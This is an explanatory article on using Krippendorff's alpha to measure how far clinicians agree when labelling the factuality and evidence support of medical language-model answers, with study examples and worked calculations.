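# Krippendorff's alpha for clinicians' judgements of factuality and evidence support

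## What agreement between clinicians measures

Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic for how closely people agree when they label the same material independently. Researchers who test medical language models (programs such as GPT-4o that answer health questions in writing) use it because they mostly depend on clinicians to judge which of a model's statements are true, and clinicians sometimes disagree. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. Suppose two clinicians label that statement factual or non-factual. One reads it as a clumsy way of saying that 400 mg is an ordinary dose which most adults tolerate, and labels it factual. The other reads "safest" literally, reasons that 200 mg can hardly be more dangerous than 400 mg, and labels it non-factual.

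GPT-4o cited a study of how the body handles the drug, which used a 400 mg dose and did not address dose safety. The study is a bad citation, but we can't tell from that whether the statement is true.

Clinicians also have no answer key, because a model that writes freely produces statements that nobody anticipated. Kim and colleagues had expert answers for all their queries, but an expert answer contains only what its author thought worth saying. The model may add a claim about dosage or a side effect that the expert never mentioned, and the clinician who labels that claim has to rely on medical knowledge and judgement. Krippendorff writes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-labelling program, that trusted standards are rarely available for labelling work in general, and that where one does exist there is little reason to have people label the material, except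 to test a small sample.

Researchers have another clinician label some of the same statements without seeing the original labels, then check how often the two sets of labels match.

### Units and labels

A unit is a single item that receives a label. The ibuprofen statement is a unit. If the annotator (the person doing the labelling) has to say whether a passage from the medical literature contains a particular medical fact, the unit is the pair of passage and fact.

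Kim and colleagues had annotators label individual statements in a model's response as factual or non-factual. A statement was factual if it was consistent with the expert answer or with established medical knowledge, and non-factual if it contradicted either one or if the annotator judged it implausible or unverifiable. Annotators can easily disagree about what is unverifiable. For example, a clinician who can't confirm a true statement about an obscure drug interaction might label it non-factual, while a colleague who treated a case last month might label it factual.

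A support label records how far a text contains what a given statement says: fully, partially or not at all. Take the statement "A poison ivy rash does not spread from person to person", and three passages that a search might return:

- "The rash is not contagious, and fluid from the blisters does not pass it on." This is full support. The reader can infer the statement directly.
- "The rash is an allergic reaction to an oil in the plant." This is partial support. The passage is relevant, but the reader has to add that one person can't catch another's allergic reaction.
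- A passage about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character. This is no support. (The other two passages are invented, but Kim and colleagues report that their system really did retrieve material on the comic-book character for a question about whether poison ivy is contagious.)

Under their definition, "no support" covers passages that contradict the statement as well as passages that don't address it. The boundary between full and partial support looks harder to apply consistently. It depends on whether the reader needs extra assumptions or outside knowledge, and people with a lot of outside knowledge may not notice when they are using it, so a dermatologist could easily label the allergy passage as full support.

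Support labels are also used to measure completeness, which is how far a response covers the must-have statements. Each must-have statement is a single fact that an adequate answer to the query has to contain. Annotators label the response as supporting each statement fully, partially or not at all. A response can be factual but incomplete. For example, it could describe the poison ivy rash accurately but omit whether the rash spreads, which the person asking needed to know.

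### Percent agreement and chance

The obvious way to compare two annotators is percent agreement, the share of double-labelled units on which both gave the same label. It is easy to compute, and medical studies often report it. For example, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians scoring model answers agreed 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another.

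The physicians may have judged more consistently on the second set, but percent agreement also depends on how common each label is, and it tends to be high when nearly every unit deserves the same one. Suppose 95 of 100 statements are factual. An annotator who labels all of them factual without reading them will agree on 95 with a colleague who labels every statement correctly. Two annotators who each assign five "non-factual" labels at random will still agree on about 90. Sets like this are common in the field. For example, when GPT-4o cited a relevant passage for a statement, Kim and colleagues' experts judged the statement factual 97.1% of the time.

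Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that 0% agreement has no useful meaning. Two people would have to differ on every unit to reach it, which is very unlikely unless they are coordinating. A figure of 77% can therefore be compared with full agreement, but not with a meaningful minimum.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected if the same labels were paired at random. This corrects for chance, because only agreement beyond the level of random pairing is evidence that the annotators were responding to the units they labelled. Alpha is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they disagree as much as random pairing would produce, and negative when they disagree more than that. For factuality, Kim and colleagues report an alpha of 0.512, roughly halfway between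 chance and perfect agreement.

How much difference the floor makes is easy to see in HealthBench, a large dataset in which physicians judged whether a model's answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so they were unanimous on 77.5%. That sounds respectable. But 77% of all the judgements were "met", and two labels drawn at random from such a pile match about 65% of the time. The physicians therefore beat random pairing by about 13 percentage points out of a possible 35. (This is a rough calculation, since about 6% of the cases had more than two physicians.)

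Agreement statistics calculate chance agreement in different ways. Cohen's kappa, a popular statistic related to alpha and used for two annotators, bases it on how often each annotator gives each label. Alpha pools everyone's labels and treats the annotators as interchangeable. Hayes and Krippendorff object that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is in effect higher when two annotators use the labels in different proportions, because the chance level is lower. Their objection seems right for a reader who wants to know whether another clinician would have given the same label. If one clinician is lenient and the other strict, that difference should lower the score.

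Chance-corrected agreement between physicians can be middling even when they can see a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians labelled short answers from five language models as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. They saw a reference answer beside each question and did not discuss the cases. The average kappa across pairs of physicians was 0.612. The questions came from flashcards for medical students, so the correct answers were about as clear-cut as they can be for open-ended medical questions.

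### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, meaning whether a second annotator with the same instructions would give the same labels. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the labels are right. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C on the mercury thermometer and by 0.4 °C on the infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. It would still be more reliable if its scale were printed two degrees too high, even though every reading would then be about two degrees too high.

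Clinicians can agree and still be wrong. Paediatricians in the United States once advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to hold back peanuts until the age of three, and now advise them to introduce peanuts in the first year. Two clinicians who missed the change would both label the old advice factual. They would agree perfectly, and no agreement statistic could reveal the error, because it is calculated only from their labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes the same problem in judgements of image quality, where validity is hard to assess because there is often no reference standard.

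Reliability is still worth measuring, because labels can't be valid without it. Artstein and Poesio's survey for computational linguists, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, calls it a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. If there are only two possible labels and two clinicians disagree about a statement, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 20 statements in 100, they have made at least 20 errors between them, and at least one of them has made ten or more. They may have made more errors than that, because both can be wrong about a statement they agree on.

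That arithmetic depends on every statement having a right label, and in medicine some arguably don't. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition, draws on a growing literature which holds that expert disagreement can reflect real uncertainty or several defensible judgements. It therefore uses physician agreement to separate cases with a consensus answer from ambiguous ones. On this view, a split between two competent clinicians can be information about the case, which is lost if the case is given a single correct label.

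Unsettled medicine causes less of the disagreement between physicians than one might expect, at least in HealthBench. In a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged some of its prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the tags. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases where the prompt contained no uncertainty, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, and 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous.

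This result is a reason not to attribute every disagreement to the difficulty of medicine, but it has limits. The tags accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained. The task also differed from factuality labelling. HealthBench physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, and two physicians can agree that a response is suitably cautious about an open question while disagreeing about the answer. Clinicians who label factuality have to judge the answer itself, so medical ambiguity may well matter more there.

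Clinicians who agree about the medicine can still give different labels. The two clinicians with the ibuprofen statement may believe the same things about the drug and differ only in what they take "safest" to claim. A clinician may also label the same statement differently on different occasions. Krippendorff calls consistency over time stability, and notes that a comparison between annotators picks up each person's instability along with the differences between people. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. When two clinicians label a statement differently, the cause may be an error, an open medical question, an ambiguous sentence or fatigue. The labels alone can't show which, and alpha counts the disagreement the same way whatever the cause.

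### Kinds of scale, and where alpha comes from

How much a disagreement should count depends on the kind of label. Labels on a nominal scale, such as ultrasound, computed tomography and radiograph, have no order. Labels on an ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high image noise, have an order but no known distance between them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, equal steps mean equal differences.

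Factual and non-factual are nominal labels. Full, partial and no support have an obvious order, which an analyst can take into account or ignore. Analysts do not always treat ordered labels as ordinal. Philipp and colleagues also had their physicians rate each question as easy, medium or hard, an ordinal scale, but they gave the ratings numerical scores and computed alpha from the squared distances between them, treating the scale as interval. Alpha was 0.208. The physicians agreed much better about whether an answer was correct than about how hard the question was, though the two figures come from different statistics, so the comparison is only rough.

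Alpha can handle all these scales because Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic classification of newspapers, broadcasts and other messages, where data are very mixed. The Annenberg School for Communication's obituary, *Klaus Krippendorff, Ph.D., Pioneer of Content Analysis and Cybernetics, Dies at 90*, dates the statistic to the late 1960s, when he joined a team preparing a report on television violence for the US government. The team had to classify programmes as violent or non-violent, but found that people perceived violence differently and worried that the data would be unreliable. Krippendorff published on the measure in 1970, and content analysts have used it since that decade. Nothing in the measure is specific to medicine. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes it as applicable wherever two or more ways of generating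 data are applied to the same set of objects and someone needs to know how far to trust the resulting data.

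## Deciding which labels are collected twice

Researchers can compute alpha only if two people have labelled some of the same units. The second label costs about as much as the first, and clinicians' time is expensive, so many teams have a second clinician label only part of the material. Which part they choose affects the alpha they get, and sometimes whether they can compute one.

### How Kim and colleagues collected their labels

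Kim and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages in medical sources and gives them to the model with the question. They used 100 queries that patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each answered all 200 queries with and without the 16 top-ranked passages, producing 800 responses.

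GPT-4o then split the responses into single statements and filtered out those with nothing to check, such as a sentence that only repeats the question. That left 15,970 statements, about 20 per response. Alpha doesn't test this step, because the annotators all worked from the same list and couldn't disagree about where one statement ends and the next begins.

Eighteen annotators made about 80,500 judgements (the first version of the paper counts 80,502, the revised version 80,482). There were four tasks:

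- Evidence retrieval: annotators compared each passage with each must-have statement for the query and chose full, partial or no support. With 1,925 must-have statements and 16 passages for each, this came to 30,800 pairs. A passage was relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partially.
- Evidence selection: annotators compared each of the 1,627 references that the models cited with the 16 passages, which came to 26,032 pairs. They marked a passage as the source if its content and its details, such as title and web address, were together enough to account for the reference. If no passage matched, the reference was the model's own.
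- Factuality: annotators read each of the 15,970 statements beside the expert answer and labelled it factual or non-factual. Where the expert answer did not cover the point, they could rely on their own expertise or an authoritative source.
- Completeness: annotators compared each must-have statement with each of the four responses to its query, 7,700 pairs in all, using the same three support labels as for retrieval.

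Nine medical students and recent graduates did the retrieval and selection tasks. Nine residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, judged factuality and completeness. Four of these doctors were in ophthalmology, three in emergency medicine, one in dermatology and one in rehabilitation medicine. The patients' queries also covered mental health and ear, nose and throat problems, so some of the doctors must have judged statements well outside their specialty. Kim and colleagues suggest that differences in background knowledge and experience may explain some of the disagreement about factuality.

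After the main annotation, a different annotator labelled a random subset from each task without seeing the original labels.

| Task | Units in the study | Units labelled twice | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieval | 30,800 | 1,280 | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 |
| Evidence selection | 26,032 | 416 | 0.926 | 0.906–0.944 |
| Factuality | 15,970 | 972 | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 |
| Completeness | 7,700 | 328 | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 |

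The intervals come from resampling the double-labelled units and indicate how much alpha might have varied with a different subset. For retrieval and completeness, Kim and colleagues merged full and partial support because the labels were so unevenly distributed. Those two alphas therefore don't show how well annotators told full from partial support.

The interval for evidence selection looks too narrow. With an alpha of 0.926, 416 independent pairs would give an interval about twice as wide, even if the labels were evenly split. The reported interval may be narrower because 416 is the number of references, each of which annotators compared with 16 passages.

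The tasks rank roughly as one would expect. Evidence selection is close to clerical work, mostly matching titles and web addresses, whereas factuality depends on what the annotator knows. It seems unlikely that the residents and fellows were simply careless, because the same group reached 0.742 on completeness. But alpha depends on how common each label is as well as on how hard the task is, so the gap between 0.512 and 0.742 may not be entirely due to difficulty.

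### One clinician's label or a panel's

Kim and colleagues based their results on the original labels and used the second labels only to compute alpha. Their alpha therefore describes the reliability of a single clinician's label, which is the right figure because every factuality score in the study is built from single labels.

Other studies average the ratings of several people, and an average is more reliable than any one rating in it. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, a statistic for numerical ratings that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. For accuracy, it was 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the mean of all five. The second value can be calculated from the first. If one rating has reliability r, the mean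 of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), and 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) is about 0.90.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single reviewer from the figure for the average, which helps when a study gives only the latter. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* had three reviewers rate 900 answers about oral cancer, and describes an average-rating correlation of 0.737 for clarity as good agreement. That implies about 0.48 for one reviewer. The 0.737 is not directly comparable with the 0.512 for factuality, because it applies to the average of three reviewers rather than to a single doctor, and because the two figures are different statistics.

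### How much to label twice

That benchmark had all three reviewers rate every answer, which is feasible with 900 answers. In a smaller follow-up by Kim and colleagues, two dermatology residents both rated every diagnosis that a model proposed for 40 patient records, with three lists of five diagnoses per record, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The study measured agreement before the senior dermatologist stepped in, which probably understates the reliability of the final labels, since those should be better than either resident's own.

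Labelling everything twice would have been much harder in the main study. If the annotators shared the work equally, each resident or fellow had already given about 2,600 labels and each student about 6,300. The subset labelled twice contained about 6% of the factuality statements and 4% of the retrieval and completeness pairs.

Double-labelling a subset can be enough, because the precision of alpha depends on how many units have two labels and hardly at all on how many have one. But the number of double-labelled units alone is a poor guide to precision. Retrieval had almost four times as many double-labelled pairs as completeness (1,280 against 328), but its interval is wider, probably because supported pairs are rare in retrieval. Only 22% of passages supported any must-have statement, and an average query had nearly ten such statements, so the great majority of pairs must have been "no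 support". Annotators agree easily about those, so alpha depends on the small number of supported pairs. The completeness labels were much more evenly split.

The same applies to factuality. Among statements that cited a source, about 3% to 5% were non-factual for GPT-4o and 6% to 15% for Llama. At those rates, 972 statements would include roughly 40 to 100 non-factual ones. A team planning a subset would do better to base its size on the expected number of rare labels than on the total number of units.

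Teams also have to choose whether to relabel scattered units or whole responses. A clinician has to read the query, the expert answer and the response before labelling one statement, but can then label the other 19 quickly. Kim and colleagues seem to have relabelled in groups, since 1,280 is exactly 80 must-have statements with 16 passages each, and 328 is 82 must-have statements with four responses each. If they drew whole queries, the 1,280 pairs came from only about eight of the 200 queries. Grouping saves reading time, but the sample then covers fewer topics, and units from the same query tend to resemble each other.

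### Random sampling or extra rare labels

A random subset has the same mix of labels as the full set, apart from sampling error, so its alpha estimates the alpha of the whole. But it may contain hardly any of the labels that matter most. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters scored 110 chatbot answers to questions from surgical patients. They agreed exactly on the clinical-risk score for 98.2% of answers, but nearly all the scores were the same. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.491, with an interval from −0.019 (no better than chance) to 1.000 (perfect agreement).

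*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* had an even more extreme case. Its evaluators put all 120 responses in the same category for whether the model had recognised the diagnosis, so there was no variation from which to estimate kappa. They agreed perfectly on harmful recommendations, but this was based on a single response that both of them flagged.

One remedy is to oversample statements likely to be non-factual, for example by drawing half of the double-labelled statements from those that the first annotator called non-factual. This gives far more information about the rare label, but it also changes alpha. Suppose that two clinicians each mislabel 5% of statements, independently and regardless of whether the statement is true. They will agree on 90.5% of statements in any sample. Their alpha will be about 0.45 if 5% of the statements are non-factual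 and 0.81 if half are, even though their accuracy is the same.

An alpha from an oversampled subset does not describe the full set of labels. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each pair so that the rare label counts only as much as it does in the full data, but this requires a record of how likely each unit was to enter the subset. If a study doesn't report the sampling proportions, its readers can't make the correction. Oversampling can also affect the second set of labels, because a clinician who notices that every second statement is wrong may start looking harder for errors than the first annotator did.

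### Who gives the second label

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pair, in which the same two people label the whole subset. This shows clearly whether one is stricter than the other. But if nine doctors produced the labels used in the results, agreement between two of them is weak evidence about the other seven.

With a rotating pool, any member of the team may relabel any other member's work. Alpha suits this design because it treats annotators as interchangeable, and the result describes the team as a whole. However, each pair of annotators shares little data. Nine annotators form 36 possible pairs, so 972 statements spread evenly would give each pair 27. That is too few to identify an annotator who reads "unverifiable" differently from the others, especially when only one or two of the 27 are non-factual.

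Some studies avoid the problem by having every annotator label the same subset. Philipp and colleagues assembled 3,800 questions with five model answers each, and all ten of their physicians rated a core of 200 questions. Every physician can be compared with every other on the same answers, but the 1,000 answers to those questions require 10,000 labels. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) did the same with five reviewers and 30 responses. It also named alpha as its main agreement statistic in advance, which guards against computing several statistics and reporting the most flattering.

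If every member of a large team contributes labels to the results, a rotating pool seems the better default, perhaps with a few dozen units that everyone labels to reveal outliers.

### Training and independence

Kim and colleagues gave their annotators written guidelines with example cases, and held meetings to settle ambiguities before the work began. The examples for the support labels show how fine the distinctions were. One text about the antidepressant escitalopram lists nausea as a side effect but doesn't mention diarrhoea or constipation, so it partially supports a statement that names all three. The same text warns that antidepressants may increase suicidal thoughts in children. According to the guidelines, it partially supports the statement that the US drug regulator has put a "black box" warning on the drug, but gives no support to the statement that the drug is not approved for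 children under 12. Without the example, a sensible clinician could easily have labelled either of these last two statements differently.

Training of this kind usually raises agreement, which is legitimate because the annotators whose labels entered the results had the same training. However, the alpha of 0.742 for completeness applies only to doctors who have studied these examples. Doctors working from the definitions alone would probably agree less. Teams also have to keep practice cases out of the double-labelled subset. If two annotators have already discussed a statement, their labels may match only because they both remember the discussion.

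The second label also has to be independent of the first. An annotator who can see that a colleague chose "factual" is likely to choose it too for a doubtful statement, and alpha will be too high. Kim and colleagues prevented this by hiding the original labels. Agreement also has to be measured before annotators resolve their differences, because afterwards no disagreements remain to count.

Both annotators in the factuality task saw the same expert answer. This was a legitimate part of the task, but it probably made their labels more similar. Alpha may therefore be lower than 0.512 for clinicians who judge statements without a reference answer.

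When to collect the second labels is also a trade-off. Kim and colleagues relabelled after the main annotation, so their alpha reflects the labels as the team produced them, including any fatigue or drift over thousands of judgements. But by then it was too late to act easily on a low figure. A pilot of 100 or so statements might have revealed the trouble with factuality while the team could still change the guidelines. Because the two checks measure different things, a team with the resources should do both.

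### When nobody labels the same unit

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, built an automated system that takes facts from hospital discharge summaries and checks whether the patient's earlier notes support them. Five clinicians tested the system, each with a different patient's admission. Each clinician judged whether the notes supported each of four facts, and whether each of four facts from one summary also appeared in another summary of the same admission. The clinicians' judgements matched the system's on 19 of 20 facts in each task.

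This looks excellent, but it doesn't show how often the clinicians would have agreed with each other. In each task one clinician disagreed with the system. Either could have been wrong, and no second clinician checked the fact. Nobody could detect whether one of the five was unusually lenient about what counts as support either, because a lenient clinician and an admission with well-supported facts produce the same labels. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate agreement between clinicians, and plan a further study with overlapping assessments.

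They also balanced the sample, with ten facts that the system had labelled supported and ten that it had not. The system found support for only 18.8% of all the facts in the physicians' summaries. They point out that the 95% describes the balanced sample.

Overlap would have required 20 more judgements per task. Most of the extra work would have been reading, since an admission had a median of 13 notes. Twenty pairs would have given only a very rough alpha, but that would have been a start. Evaluations of discharge summaries can include overlap. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and reports agreement between raters of 0.866 on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected statistic.

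Kim and colleagues' own paper has a similar gap. To test whether their findings held on new material, they repeated the evaluation on 45 published clinical cases from the *JAMA* journals, using Llama's answers without retrieval, with standard retrieval and with improved retrieval. Annotators followed the same guidelines and did not know which version had produced an answer, but they labelled each item only once, so there is no alpha for these cases.

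The main study's alpha of 0.512 is a reasonable guess for the journal cases, but nobody has measured alpha for them. Using 0.512 assumes that clinicians agree about the journal cases as well as they do about the main study's even mix of patients' questions and exam questions, which may well be false. The mix of labels is probably different too, because Llama makes more errors than GPT-4o, and that alone would change alpha.

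### How often medical evaluations report agreement

Recent reviews give only a partial answer. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examines 71 studies in which people judged language models' health answers. "Reliability" in the title mostly means whether the models' answers can be trusted, rather than agreement between judges. The reviewers recorded who judged the answers, on what criteria and with what scales, but they do not list agreement between the judges among the items they extracted.

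The details they did record suggest that agreement deserves more attention. Of the 71 studies, 22 had only one or two evaluators and another 25 had three to five. Five studies did not define the qualities they asked evaluators to rate. The limitation reported most often was the subjectivity of human judgement, which some studies attributed to insufficient training or the difficulty of telling neighbouring scores apart. Yang and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and practice rounds before the evaluation.

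*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of work on children's medical records, found 33 studies that compared a model with human labels. Of these, 26 used more than one annotator, and the other seven either had a single annotator or did not report having more. At most about four in five could therefore have reported agreement between annotators. The true share may be lower, because annotators who divide the records among themselves, as the five clinicians did with the discharge summaries, never label the same unit.

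## Computing nominal alpha from paired labels

Once some units have two labels, alpha takes a few minutes to compute with a calculator. In an invented example, two team members each give the same 200 pairs a support label of none, partial or full. Each pair consists of a passage and a must-have statement, like the pairs in Kim and colleagues' retrieval task.

### The table of labels

The raw data form a table with one row per unit. The first few rows might look like this:

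| Pair | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | none | partial |
| 3 | full | full |
| 4 | partial | (missing) |

The analyst first drops every unit with only one label, such as the fourth pair, because there is no second label to compare. The dropped labels don't count towards the estimate of chance either. In Kim and colleagues' factuality task, this leaves the 972 statements with two labels.

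Suppose that 200 pairs are left after this step, with these labels:

| Labels given | Pairs |
|---|---|
| both none | 150 |
| both partial | 8 |
| both full | 16 |
| one none, one partial | 12 |
| one none, one full | 4 |
| one partial, one full | 10 |

The annotators agreed on 150 + 8 + 16 = 174 pairs and disagreed on 26. Percent agreement is 174/200, or 87%.

### The coincidence matrix

The next step is to arrange the labels in a coincidence matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each label. Each unit's pair of labels goes into the table twice, once in each order. A pair of "none" and "partial" adds 1 to the cell in the "none" row and "partial" column, and 1 to the cell in the "partial" row and "none" column. A pair of two "none" labels adds 2 to the cell in the "none" row and "none" column.

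| | none | partial | full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **none** | 300 | 12 | 4 | 316 |
| **partial** | 12 | 16 | 10 | 38 |
| **full** | 4 | 10 | 32 | 46 |
| **Total** | 316 | 38 | 46 | 400 |

Each row total is the number of times the annotators used that label. They assigned 400 labels, two for each of the 200 pairs. Agreements are on the diagonal, and disagreements are in the other cells.

The coincidence matrix does not record which annotator gave which label, unlike an ordinary cross-tabulation, which puts one annotator's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. Swapping the two labels of any unit therefore leaves the coincidence matrix unchanged.

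### Observed and expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of the matrix that lies off the diagonal:

2 × (12 + 4 + 10) / 400 = 52/400 = 0.130

This is simply the other side of 87% agreement.

For expected disagreement, imagine writing the 400 labels on slips of paper and drawing two at random. The first can be any of 400 slips and the second any of the remaining 399, so there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 possible draws. The draws that give two different labels, counted in one order only, are:

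- none and partial: 316 × 38 = 12,008
- none and full: 316 × 46 = 14,536
- partial and full: 38 × 46 = 1,748

These add up to 28,292, or 56,584 when both orders count. Expected disagreement is therefore:

56,584 / 159,600 = 0.3545

Alpha is one minus the ratio of the two disagreements:

1 − 0.130/0.3545 = 1 − 0.367 = 0.633

Random pairing of the same labels would make about 71 of the 200 pairs differ, but only 26 did, so the annotators avoided about 63% of the disagreement expected by chance. Random pairing would match about 65% of the pairs, mostly because "none" is so common, which is why 87% agreement gives a much lower alpha.

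### The general formula

The same calculation works for other kinds of label if the analyst changes how much each disagreement counts. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures of data quality for medical AI, gives the general formula, which in two parts is:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ = (1/n) × Σ oₖₗ δₖₗ

Dₑ = (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σ nₖ nₗ δₖₗ

Here n is the number of labels that have a partner (400 in the example), oₖₗ is the entry in row k and column l of the coincidence matrix, and nₖ is the total for label k. The sums run over every cell. The difference function δₖₗ sets how far apart labels k and l are.

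For nominal labels, the difference function is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ, so a none/full disagreement counts the same as a none/partial one. This is questionable for support labels, which have an order, and an ordinal or merged analysis of the same 200 pairs would give a different alpha. For numerical scores, the difference function is usually the square of the gap between them.

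With nominal labels the formula shrinks to one line. Krippendorff points out that the analyst only needs the cells on one side of the diagonal, since the other side repeats them:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × (sum of the oₖₗ) / (sum of the nₖnₗ)

In the example this is 1 − 399 × 26 / 28,292, which is again 0.633.

Factuality has only two labels, so the denominator is the product of their counts. Krippendorff illustrates this case with two observers, Meg and Owen, who each labelled ten items 0 or 1. They agreed on six items and disagreed on four. Of their 20 labels, 14 were 0 and 6 were 1, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095. Their 60% agreement was barely better than random pairing would produce.

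### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

Alpha is 1 only if observed disagreement is exactly zero. If the annotators in the example had agreed on every pair, all 400 entries would lie on the diagonal, and the fraction would be zero whatever the mix of labels.

Alpha is 0 when observed disagreement equals expected disagreement. In the example, this would happen if the annotators differed on about 71 pairs, and they would still have agreed on about 129.

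Alpha is negative when the annotators disagree more than shuffled labels would. In the extreme case with two labels and two annotators, the annotators differ on every unit. Each label then makes up half of the total, and alpha for 200 units is −0.995. The formula allows negative values, although the documentation of medkit, a Python library for medical text, describes alpha as a number between 0 and 1.

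A small negative alpha is usually sampling error around zero, but a large negative one suggests something systematic. One clinician may have used 1 for "factual" and the other 1 for "non-factual", which is a reason to check the coding before interpreting the value as disagreement.

### Units with more than two labels

Krippendorff's best-known test data show how to handle three or more labels per unit. Four observers sorted 12 units into five categories, numbered 1 to 5, and seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Alpha doesn't depend on who gave which label, so it is enough to list what each unit received:

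| Units | Labels received |
|---|---|
| 1 | three 1s |
| 2 | three 2s and one 3 |
| 3 and 4 | four 3s each |
| 5 and 9 | four 2s each |
| 6 | one 1, one 2, one 3 and one 4 |
| 7 | four 4s |
| 8 | three 1s and one 2 |
| 10 | three 5s |
| 11 | two 1s |
| 12 | one 3 |

Unit 12 has a lone label and drops out, which leaves 40 labels.

Unit 2 has the labels 2, 2, 3 and 2. These form 12 ordered pairs, of which six are (2, 2), three are (2, 3) and three are (3, 2). If each pair added 1 to the matrix, the unit would count six times as much as a unit with two labels, although it has only twice as many labels. Krippendorff therefore divides each pair's weight by the number of labels in the unit minus one, which is 3 here. Unit 2 then adds 2 to the cell (2, 2) and 1 to each of the cells (2, 3) and (3, 2). These add up to 4, the number of labels in the unit.

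Only units 2, 6 and 8 contain disagreements, and after the division their entries on one side of the diagonal sum to 4. The ten products of category totals sum to 608, so alpha is 1 − 39 × 4 / 608 = 0.743.

The weighting matters more as the number of annotators grows. Ten physicians rated Philipp and colleagues' core questions, which gave up to 90 ordered pairs of labels per answer. The division reduces the weight of an answer with 90 pairs from that of 45 two-label answers to that of five.

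With two categories, an analyst can skip the matrix. *RedactionBench* (2026), which tests the removal of sensitive text from documents, has a different number of annotators for different text fragments. For a unit with m labels, n₀ of one kind and n₁ of the other, its formula for observed disagreement calculates 2 × n₀ × n₁ / (m − 1), then sums the results over all units and divides by the total number of labels. A statement that two clinicians called factual and a third called non-factual adds 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2 to the sum. If the third clinician had not labelled it, the statement would add nothing to the sum and two labels to the total.

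### Missing labels

Alpha uses all the labels from any unit that has at least two. Fleiss' kappa, another common statistic for several annotators, assumes in its standard form that every unit has the same number of labels, so analysts often delete incomplete units before computing it.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested both approaches on simulated data. They generated labels for 100 units in three settings, with five or ten raters and two, three or five categories, then deleted some labels completely at random. With half the labels deleted, alpha was on average within 1% of its true value in every setting. Fleiss' kappa, computed only on complete units, was too low by 24% to 26%.

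This is probably because hardly any complete units were left. If each label has a 50% chance of surviving, all five labels survive on only about 3 units in 100. Alpha could still use every unit with at least two labels.

Zapf and colleagues' result depends on the labels being missing at random. That assumption is reasonable if a clinician ran out of time or a computer chose the subset at random, but not if clinicians skip the statements they find difficult. Suppose that in the 200-pair example the second annotator had left half of each kind of disputed pair blank and labelled everything else as before. The 13 blank pairs would drop out, and alpha would rise from 0.633 to 0.773 even though the annotators agreed on no more pairs. No version of the formula can correct for this, so a team that lets its annotators abstain should report how often they did, and preferably on which units.

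### Scott's pi and the two kappas

Alpha is closely related to several other coefficients, which mostly differ in how they define chance. Scott's pi, for two annotators, also pools everyone's labels, but it corresponds to putting the first slip of paper back before drawing the second, so there are 400 × 400 possible draws instead of 400 × 399. In the example, expected disagreement becomes 0.3537 and pi is 0.632, compared with 0.633 for alpha.

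Alpha's version is more sensible, because a label can't be paired with itself. Artstein and Poesio call alpha's estimate of chance unbiased and pi's biased. In practice, the difference matters only in small samples. For Meg and Owen's ten items, pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095. For Kim and colleagues' 972 statements, the two would differ only in the fourth decimal place.

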